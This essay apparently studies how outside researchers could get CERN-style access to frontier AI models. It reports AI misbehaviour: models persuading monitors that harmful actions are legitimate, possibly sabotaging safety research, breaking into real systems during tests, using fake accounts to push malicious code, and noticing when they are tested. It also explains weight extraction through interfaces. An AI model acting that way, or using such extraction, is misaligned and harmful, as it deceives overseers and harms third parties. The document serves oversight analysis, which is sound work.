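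In practice, *p* would vary greatly with a person's place on the access ladder. If 50 staff members can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them in a year, the yearly risk of a loss is 4.88 per cent. Adding 12,000 researchers who can only send the model questions, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of getting the weights out, raises that risk to 4.99 per cent.

These figures are invented, and they cover only theft of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect a model's outputs, because a rival can learn from them. But if the real gap between the two kinds of access is close to this large, a project trying to protect its weights should spend most of its effort on the 50.

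Requiring two people for any operation that could release the weights would also help. If each of 50 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going bad in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 4.9 per cent, but the chance that two or more do is only about 0.12 per cent, and they would still have to find each other. With 500 people the chance of two or more rises to 9 per cent, so the rule works much better in a small group.

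### When one person's risk affects another's

These calculations all assume that breaches are independent, and often they wouldn't be. A government could put pressure on every researcher at its national laboratories in the same month. A flaw in shared software could expose everyone at once, or a vetting office could make the same mistake about a hundred people.

In an extreme case, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a single event compromises all 50 people, and otherwise none are compromised. Each person is as risky as before, but the chance of any breach falls from 4.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so the formula can overstate the danger when people's risks are linked. But the two-person rule is then useless, because the second person is compromised whenever the first one is. A project could guard against this by requiring approval from people with different employers and from different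 countries. This would be easier for a project than for a single company, and users would help.

Attackers also choose their targets. A spy service with 1,000 people on the job looks for researchers who are in debt, angry or careless. A larger group gives it more people to choose from, so *p* for the weakest member may matter more than the average *p*.

It is unclear whether users would be riskier than employees, who can also be bribed or blackmailed. But a user travels between institutions, and her university's computers may be much less secure than the project's. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that homes, shared offices and conferences offer weaker physical protection than a controlled site. A project could respond by keeping its users' work on its own machines.

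### Secrets that people carry in their heads

Securing a model's weights does not protect what researchers know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the methods behind AI progress "algorithmic insights" and treat them as something to protect separately. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, improvements in these methods halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

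A rival with computers and skilled engineers can use a stolen method in every later model, although the method gives it nothing to run straight away. Without those resources, the method is of little use. Some of the most valuable methods are also very short. Experts at RAND's workshop said that the idea behind the transformer, the design used in most large language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

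Limits on bandwidth cannot stop people from revealing what they know. RAND's experts were most worried about people, including staff who give something away by accident at a conference, and they thought even amateurs could exploit what former employees know. As the main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up information so that few people know the whole of any method. That would deprive a project of the shared understanding that CERN's collaborations rely on.

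The precautions at the lower levels of RAND's scale for insights resemble good industry practice and disrupt little. The top two levels may require government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. An academic who couldn't discuss her work or go to conferences would soon lose much of what made her university job worth keeping.

A project doesn't have to protect its weights and its insights equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. That would suit outside researchers quite well, since they could talk fairly freely about their methods while the weights stayed secure. The project would have to accept that some of its ideas would leak.

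Alignment researchers would often produce the ideas a project wanted to keep secret. One of RAND's examples of a valuable insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It makes models better at following their users' intentions and much more useful. If a company had kept it secret, its rivals and everyone else's alignment research would have fallen behind. RAND takes no position on which insights developers should share.

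Secrets also go out of date, some within weeks. A project could set an expiry date for each secret when a researcher learns it, which would be easier on her than a general ban on discussing her work for years after she leaves.

### When a government narrows access

In late 2026 the US government tried to restrict who could work on one kind of AI research. In July of that year, Anthropic had openly published two results its researchers reached with the model Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes them as an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and an attack on a weakened form of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

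Later findings stayed secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

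On 5 December the companies issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The statement did not mention a pause. VandeHei wrote the next day that it was unclear whether every company had agreed to one, but Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed.

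The NSA is considering whether to require US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, according to a Reuters report relayed in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). The agency would also get the first look at important findings.

These restrictions applied to the companies' own employees, so being an employee would not have protected anyone's access. A clearance rule would affect users from abroad most, because the United States normally grants security clearances only to its own citizens. Someone in the Italian physicist's position on an AI project could lose her place because of a discovery she had nothing to do with.

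The companies made these discoveries in cryptography while testing what new models could do, and outside alignment researchers would want to do the same kind of testing. One of them might come across something that a member state wanted to classify immediately. The project's founding agreement would need to specify which states could classify findings, for how long, and whether researchers from other member states could still see the work. Otherwise the country hosting the computers would probably decide.

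### The case against secrecy

The companies themselves gave a reason to keep such research open when they noted in their joint statement that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Secrecy has already made the December findings of encryption flaws hard to judge. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) observes that the companies named no affected algorithm. On 2 December, an NSA notice called the discoveries a significant threat, while a joint statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments may be true, but outside cryptographers can't check them.

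Outsiders could check the July results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was subtler, and experts had to examine it. A claim that a frontier model is safe is more like the AES result, since no quick test can settle it. A project that lets only a small team see the evidence shuts out most of the people who could find the mistakes.

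I think the argument for temporary secrecy is strong in cryptography, because publishing a weakness before people have replaced the affected systems helps attackers. The secrecy can also end. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027, and publication should do little harm once everyone else has done the same.

Secrecy about a fault in a frontier model may have no end date, because the project could always argue that its next model might share the fault. Meanwhile, people would be relying on a model without knowing its weaknesses. The project could keep the details secret but let the researcher who found the fault report it to reviewers in every member state, without asking the director first.

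## Trials of outside access to frontier models

AI companies and governments have tried several ways of letting outside researchers study frontier models. All are much smaller than CERN's user programme, and in most the company that owns the model sets the terms.

| Arrangement | Who employs or pays the researcher | What the researcher can reach |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of a risk report | METR, a non-profit | Anthropic's internal version of the report |
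| METR's embedded team | METR | Most of what Anthropic's own risk staff can see |
| AI Security Institute testing | The British government | Some models before release |
| Alignment Project | Home institutions, through grants | Cloud computing, but no special access to models |
| Anthropic's fellowships | An outside staffing company, with Anthropic's money | Mostly public models |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Home institutions | The internals of open-weight models, over a network |
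| Facebook's dual affiliation | A university and Facebook | Facebook's computers, data and engineers |

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, based in Berkeley, California, tests frontier AI models. In October 2026 it published a review of one section of Anthropic's report on the danger from its own models. The section covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursuing the wrong aims could do great damage.

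The public version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues that the company's models are unlikely to be good at causing harm in secret, and that a severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other faults might appear only in certain situations, but Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the harm from them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on a longer, internal version of the text. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers changed some wording and improved their methods after hearing Anthropic's comments, but kept all their conclusions.

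They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of 15 July 2026. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. If so, the next model could be dangerous even with the same safeguards. They also found the report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

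One problem concerned a benchmark of how well the models could act covertly, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic used the scores to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. But the benchmark left out some tricks, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and models later used tricks of this kind in real incidents. Some of those incidents also involved a severe, previously unknown fault that appeared only in particular circumstances. Anthropic had argued that such a fault was unlikely.

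The internal report included examples of worrying behaviour and described how Anthropic's monitoring had responded, but Anthropic left these out of the public version. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that models were more likely than it suggested to sabotage safety research in two ways. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the removed items.

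This is good evidence that outsiders can learn something important from a company's records without access to the weights. But nobody outside can check whether the examples justified the change of opinion, and the reviewers saw only the examples Anthropic chose to include in its report.

Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a critical review to be published. Its veto still makes the published reviews hard to interpret, because the public might never hear about a review it had blocked. A project could reduce this problem by publishing successive drafts. In May 2026, METR published both its original review of an earlier Anthropic report and an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could compare the two.

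### Six evaluators inside the company

Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic announced much broader terms of access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions.

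Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. It withholds customers' data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models. Anthropic worries that the designs might leak because the evaluators also work with other companies, and it thinks the designs seldom matter for judging risk. Its staff can approve an exception when the designs do matter.

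Anthropic has three tiers for outside evaluators, which 春夏冬 sets out:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic decides a narrow investigation needs | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Their findings without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories |
| 3 | Nearly what an employee can, including how Anthropic trains models and how its safeguards work in practice | The same as in tier 2 |

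METR is the only evaluator in tier 3. Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into a category it can remove, though METR may say publicly how much access it had.

These terms are probably the closest any AI company has come to treating outsiders as CERN treats its users. Like CERN users, the six work for an employer elsewhere and use the host's premises and equipment. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, according to 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR gets its money from individuals, charities and public bodies.

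But the six are there to judge how dangerous Anthropic's models are, while a CERN user goes to Geneva to do research. Anthropic's announcement doesn't cover an alignment researcher who wants to spend six months developing a new way to train honest models. It also limits the arrangement to a small team under an enforceable contract. Other METR staff have no part in the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

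Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

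The objection about authority seems right, and an international project could meet it by writing the evaluators' access into its founding agreement. Friendships would be harder to deal with. Few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another.

### What METR found with more access

In another study, METR had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use.

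They also received benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they did not ask to try those models and were not given the chance.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

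METR could publish its conclusions, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

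Anthropic's risk report shows how much difference this can make. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

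The difference matters because Anthropic had set a threshold for research by AI, meant to give early warning of danger. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

METR's presence also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts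 and found nothing else as serious.

Outside evaluators also create security risks. In March 2026, thieves stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got any sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An organisation with a few dozen staff will struggle to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, so Anthropic was sensible to give company hardware to the six.

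### Other evaluators, and who pays them

In July 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, published a pilot review of Anthropic's assessments of chemical and biological risks. Anthropic gave it an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 of its questions over two months, but kept the right to veto or redact the review. SecureBio agreed with the company that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 helping someone make a known chemical or biological weapon was very low but not negligible.

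The consulting firm Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic would prefer evaluators to get their money from governments or from a fund with many contributors, but 春夏冬 notes that no such source exists yet. CERN doesn't have this problem because each home institution pays its own people. A frontier project could ask member states to fund its outside evaluators through national research agencies, so that the people running the project couldn't cut their pay.

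Even a well-paid evaluator with full access might not know what to look for. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, calls for expert evaluators and tests that other people can repeat. Only the six METR employees with access to Anthropic's internal tools can repeat one another's work.

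### Government testers and their university posts

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose auditors looked for sandbagging models in the experiment described earlier, also tests companies' models before release. Companies give it access voluntarily. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The American testers got past most of the built-in safeguards they tried on the Claude model.

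In a later evaluation by the Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). An outside researcher can therefore harm people who have never heard of the project. CERN's insurance for harm that users do to others was not written for such cases, and a project would have to decide in advance who pays.

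Anthropic and the Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because Anthropic's training had improved them or because they had realised they were being tested. Companies naturally prefer the first explanation, so outside testers are useful. But to settle the question, the testers would probably need to look inside the models or see how Anthropic had trained them.

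Yarin Gal, a computer scientist, and Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist, both served as research directors at the Institute while remaining at Oxford. Like the Heilbronn fellows at GCHQ, they divided their time between a university and the government. They were well-known professors, though, and could probably negotiate terms that a junior lecturer with a full teaching load couldn't.

### Paying for research at a distance

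The Institute also funds outside researchers. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. The total had reached £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 projects in 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That averages about £450,000 per project. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*.

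More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and about one in 13 succeeded. The Institute's staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. The number of applications is some of the best evidence that many researchers would work on alignment without leaving their universities, although applying for a grant is easier than spending months in a secure room.

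The three examples the Institute chose to describe vary widely. Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is building an AI system designed to be safe from the start. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives to study how people might control AI. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

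None of this seems to require anyone else's secret models. Besides money, the Alignment Project offers researchers computing, for which Amazon Web Services has provided up to £5 million in credits, as the UK government announced at the launch. It doesn't offer access to the internals of frontier models. The project reproduces the home institution's role in the CERN model quite well, but it has no equivalent of the host laboratory.

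Companies supply part of the money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and The Alignment Project also lists Microsoft among its backers. Applications went through the Institute's reviewers and moderation board rather than the companies, which should make it harder for a company to keep funding from research it dislikes. A company could still decline to contribute to the next round.

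### Fellowships and free credits

AI companies also run their own programmes. Anthropic's fellowships, as advertised for 2026, last four months and pay $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. An outside staffing company employs the fellows, and Anthropic's researchers supervise them. The fellows aim to publish a paper at the end.

The fellows mostly use open-weight models and the interfaces available to paying customers. This keeps the security risk small and makes their work easier for others to repeat. But a fellow who wants to know what happened during a training run has to ask her supervisor, and can learn only what the supervisor is free to tell her. A fellow who hopes for a job at Anthropic afterwards also has less of the independence that makes a university researcher valuable.

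OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives researchers up to $1,000 in credits to use OpenAI's models through the ordinary commercial interface. That pays for thousands of short questions, enough for many black-box experiments. The credits may be very helpful to academics whose universities won't pay for AI services, but they don't let researchers see anything that other customers can't.

In 2023 OpenAI also set aside $10 million for research on aligning superhuman AI, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. Half of each fellowship was a stipend and half was for computing and other research costs. The students stayed at their universities. Like the Alignment Project, the program provided funding without solving the problem of access.

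### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers study the internals of open-weight models over a network. It is based at Northeastern University in Boston and funded by the US National Science Foundation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model's middle layers register that someone is testing it:

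1. On her own computer, she writes a short program that gives the model a prompt and marks a layer whose numbers she wants to read or change. Software called NNsight turns this into a set of instructions.
2. NNsight sends the instructions to NDIF's computers, where they wait their turn.
3. NDIF already has the model loaded, and many researchers share the same copy.
4. The model starts to process her prompt. At the layer she marked, the system reads or replaces the numbers and then lets the model continue.
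5. NDIF sends back only the values she asked to save.

This saves a university a great deal of money. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models NDIF has offered, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is far more than the memory of any single graphics processor of its time.

NDIF has no need to hide the weights, since anyone can download them. A frontier project would have to, and a flexible interface can leak them. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*:

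*y* = *Wx*

If the researcher can choose *x* and read *y*, she can set the first number in *x* to 1 and all the others to 0. *y* is then exactly the first column of *W*. She moves the 1 to the second position to get the second column, and so on. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, 10,000 inputs give her all 100 million weights.

Those weights would take up 200 megabytes. If the project limited the outgoing connection to one megabit a second, sending them out would take about 27 minutes. Copying a whole frontier model this way would still take months, but a rival could learn something about the model's design from even one table.

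A project could stop this by refusing to let anyone set the exact input to a layer and read its raw output. But researchers often do almost the same thing for good reasons, replacing the numbers at one layer to see what changes at the next. The project might return a summary instead, such as how often the change made the model lie. It could also limit how many different inputs one person may try.

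Even ordinary outputs can reveal a little about a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models through the commercial interface for less than $20. That layer turns a short list of numbers into a score for every possible next word, so the scores from thousands of prompts vary in only as many independent ways as the list has numbers. An attacker can count those ways to find the length of the list, which is the model's width, and then work out the layer itself, apart from a mathematical transformation. OpenAI changed its interface after the researchers warned the company.

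### Work that becomes slow or impossible

Some research needs too much data to send to the researcher's own computers. One common method is to train a second, smaller network to sort a model's activations into recognisable concepts, which may require activations from a billion tokens. For a layer that computes 10,000 numbers per token, sending all those activations at one megabit a second would take five years, so the researcher would have to train the second network on the project's computers.

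Lasting changes to the model are also awkward to support because they would take more computing power. Many people can share one copy of a model as long as each person's changes last for only one run. But someone who fine-tunes the weights needs a separate set of changes, which the project must store and load for her, and substantial retraining may require a separate copy of the whole model.

### Keeping secrets from both sides

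Outside testers sometimes have secrets to protect too. A government that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge may not want the company to see its questions, because the company could then train the model to answer those questions harmlessly. A secure enclave can hide the government's questions from the company and the company's secrets from the government.

The company and the government first agree on a program to run the test. The enclave's hardware keeps everything in its memory encrypted so that outsiders, including the people who operate the computer, can't read it. The hardware also produces a signed record of which program it has loaded. Both sides check this record before sending the keys that unlock the weights and the questions. The program then runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to, such as a score.

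OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for studying data without copying it, tried this with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for a secret one. The trial was therefore a good check that the steps work in the right order, but it couldn't show whether an enclave would protect a model that needs many processors, or withstand an attack by a determined state.

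Enclaves suit a fully designed test better than exploratory interpretability research, because both sides would have to inspect every new program. OpenMined has also tried a workflow in which outsiders write code using fake data, and a company then reviews it and runs it on the real data. Researchers used this workflow to study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. It spares the reviewers most of the failed attempts, but someone at the company still has to read the code.

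### Sharing a professor with Facebook

In 2018 Facebook was encouraging computer science professors to take jobs in its AI laboratory while keeping their university posts. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, was also a professor at New York University and publicly recommended the arrangement. Some professors would spend 80 per cent of their time at the company and 20 per cent at the university.

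Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, professors at Berkeley and the University of Illinois, objected to professors splitting their time between a university and a company in *You Cannot Serve Two Masters* (2018). They argued that people can't split their attention as neatly as their contracted hours, and that students, teaching and the running of departments would suffer. They also worried about conflicts of interest, since a professor who works mostly for Facebook may steer students towards problems that Facebook cares about and may be reluctant to criticise it.

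LeCun answered that both sides gain. Professors get computers, data and engineers that no university can afford, and Facebook's laboratory published much of its research. Many professors could also leave for industry full-time, so a university that refuses to share one might lose her.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin (2024) found that after AI professors left for industry, students from their universities founded fewer AI start-ups. This supports Recht and his colleagues' fear that students suffer when their teachers are absent. It also supports LeCun's argument, if sharing a professor stops her from leaving. Nobody seems to have compared the students of shared professors with those of full-time ones.

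A CERN user who spends most of the year in Geneva may see little of her students, but CERN can't threaten her income. An AI project that wanted independent researchers should therefore be wary of paying most of a professor's salary, even though many professors would welcome the money. It could instead pay the university to hire a replacement teacher.

### How much a clean record would prove

Even a small trial can show that a company will sometimes publish a critical review, or that outside scrutiny can turn up an overlooked incident, because one example is enough. Failure rates are much harder to estimate from a few cases, especially when the company chooses the evaluators and can decline requests. The companies that volunteer may also be the ones with the least to hide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the idea of embedded evaluators, but OpenAI had announced no plan to admit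 any when six arrived at Anthropic.

The trials say even less about security. Suppose *n* people each work inside a project for a year and none causes a breach. The highest yearly risk per person, *p*, that fits this record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level comes from

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

A year without a breach by METR's six evaluators would be compatible with an annual risk of up to 39 per cent per person. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 person-years without a breach, which would take six people 500 years or 500 people six years. The calculation also assumes that the project would notice a theft, and a competent spy would try to avoid detection.

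## Proposals for staffing an international AI project

An international project would need far more outside researchers than the six METR evaluators at Anthropic, and its designers have little experience to draw on. Several published designs for a "CERN for AI" cover computers, budgets and voting rules in some detail, but most include little about who would employ the researchers.

### A safety project that borrows its models

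*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and on ITER, an international nuclear fusion project. It would do only safety research. It would have its own computers and engineers, but would study AI companies' models under agreements with them. It would recruit leading experts, including some who don't yet work on AI safety.

An international AI project might pull safety researchers out of the AI companies, where they can see how models are made. Ho and colleagues suggest that these researchers keep their jobs and take a second appointment or an advisory role in the project. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes the same suggestion and also warns that companies might do less safety research of their own if an international body did it for them.

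These dual appointments closely resemble CERN's user arrangement, but they are meant for people at AI companies. Ho and colleagues do not say who would pay a university researcher or whether she could keep her post. Companies would also be paying some of the people who study their models, which would reduce some of the independence that makes outside researchers attractive.

Ho and colleagues are more specific about security. A participant might copy a model's weights, use its outputs to train an imitation, or learn enough about its design and training to build another. They would therefore have the project restrict membership, compartmentalize information and review research internally. They think researchers can develop tests through an ordinary interface. Interpretability research needs a model's weights and design, but perhaps not those of the newest models.

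There is also a political case for a project limited to safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that plans for an international monopoly on advanced AI face some of the obstacles that have long hindered plans for international control of atomic energy. Joint safety research might succeed even if those plans fail, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about technology that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

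Rendall and colleagues propose first bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. If Chinese researchers later joined a shared project, most would probably stay with their employers in China, so a project that hired only its own staff might never recruit them.

### A talent hub in Europe

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants Europe to build its own frontier models. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), the think tank's first report on the subject, estimates the cost at about €31.5 billion over three years. Most of this would be spent on buying and housing computer chips. A staff of 3,000, at an average of €500,000 a year each, would cost €4.5 billion over that period, a seventh of the total.

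Juijn and colleagues would put the researchers in a single "talent hub", with the computers at up to five other sites. They accept that a scattered project would be open to more people and a wider range of opinions, but they think it would fail to compete, because good AI researchers are scarce and learn a lot from working near one another.

The report also states that CERN employs some 70 per cent of the world's leading particle physicists. This can't be right, since CERN has nearly five users for every post on its budget. The mistake matters because an argument for gathering researchers in one place doesn't show that they should share an employer. A talent hub could leave most of its researchers on other payrolls, as CERN does.

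Juijn and colleagues propose two tiers of security. Most research would be protected at levels 1 and 2 of RAND's five-level scale. Sensitive work would be protected at levels 3 and 4, and the staff who do it would face occasional integrity tests. Interpretability research would be in the lower tier, where companies could also take part. This would suit outside researchers, but any model that exceeded the project's risk thresholds would move to the upper tier, so outsiders could study the internals only of models below those thresholds.

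*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the think tank's follow-up report, drops the idea that nearly everyone should work in one place. It borrows from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which pays outside researchers to work on ambitious problems. Programme Directors would run five- to seven-year projects and give grants to universities, institutes and companies. In-house teams would do work that needs close collaboration or tight security. Programmes in the upper security tier would almost always be in-house, with very little outside collaboration.

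Many grant-holders could keep their jobs, but they would not be quite like CERN users, whose institutions pay them to come. A Programme Director who disliked a professor's findings could end her grant. The professor would still have her salary, but a postdoctoral researcher paid entirely from the same grant would lose her job. A university contract protects a researcher's independence only if the university would keep paying her without the project's money.

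Petropoulos and colleagues also expect companies to contribute staff to some programmes in exchange for part of the rights to any inventions. They hope visiting scientists and engineers will take new techniques back to their home institutions. But they don't propose an equivalent of CERN's rules on who insures these people, disciplines them and answers for their conduct.

One proposed safeguard could end a visitor's work early. The project would agree in advance on warning signs that trigger changes to its governance, such as wider security clearances, more vetting or more centralisation. This is sensible, but a researcher who had arranged two years' leave to join an open programme might find after one year that it had closed to her.

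### What became of the European plan

In 2025 the European Commission announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy* urged the Commission to make RAISE the research arm of a CERN for AI. It asked for a central hub that could pay competitive wages, a network of research programmes across Europe, and independence from the Commission.

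Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, argue in Science|Business that the European Commission has built nothing like CERN. They describe its AI for Science initiative, RAISE, as largely a bundle of calls for grant applications under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. If RAISE amounts to no more than that, European researchers can stay in their jobs, but they have no host laboratory to visit.

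Hoos and Irgens list six reasons for CERN's success. One is that scientists come from all over Europe for varying periods and then return to their home institutions, research groups and companies. They value this because the scientists take home what they have learned.

A security officer at a frontier AI project would see visitors taking knowledge back to their universities as a leak. Petropoulos and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping outsiders away from sensitive work, so that visitors have only harmless knowledge to take home. But universities would then learn the least about the most important models. A better rule might depend on the kind of knowledge. A visitor could take home a new test for deception as soon as she finished it, while keeping confidential how the project trained the model she tested it on.

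### Brundage's secure project

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (2024) that a growing coalition of companies and countries start by building data centres that meet RAND's highest security level. The members would then work together on safety, and only after that on making AI more capable.

Brundage wants scientists around the world to be able to study the internals of the most capable models, through specially designed interfaces, by working on site, or both. Experts from rival companies would test one another's models. The project would also try dividing up its secrets, so that one person could leak only a few of them, though Brundage worries that this could make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

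The plan offers companies and countries several reasons to join, including revenue, prestige and influence. Universities would have to release some of their best people, but Brundage gives them no particular reason to do so. He also leaves open whether the project would be a government agency, a non-profit or something else, so it is unclear who would employ the researchers.

Much depends on whether other frontier projects would continue. Forethought notes that most proposals would end them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a US-led partnership that would begin with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Rendall and colleagues cite a Forethought paper by William MacAskill alongside Brundage's plan when they discuss an international monopoly.

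If the project had a monopoly on frontier AI development, a researcher could not leave to work for a rival. But if the project expelled her, she would have no frontier model to study, though her university could still pay her. Without a monopoly, she could take her work to another developer, but she might also take the project's secrets.

### The case for keeping an outside job

The strongest practical reason for adopting CERN's user model is recruitment. Juijn and colleagues report that 55 per cent of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain, so a hub in the EU would have to persuade many people to move. Some have children at school or partners who can't easily change jobs, and others like teaching. The British government's Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from people who could stay where they were.

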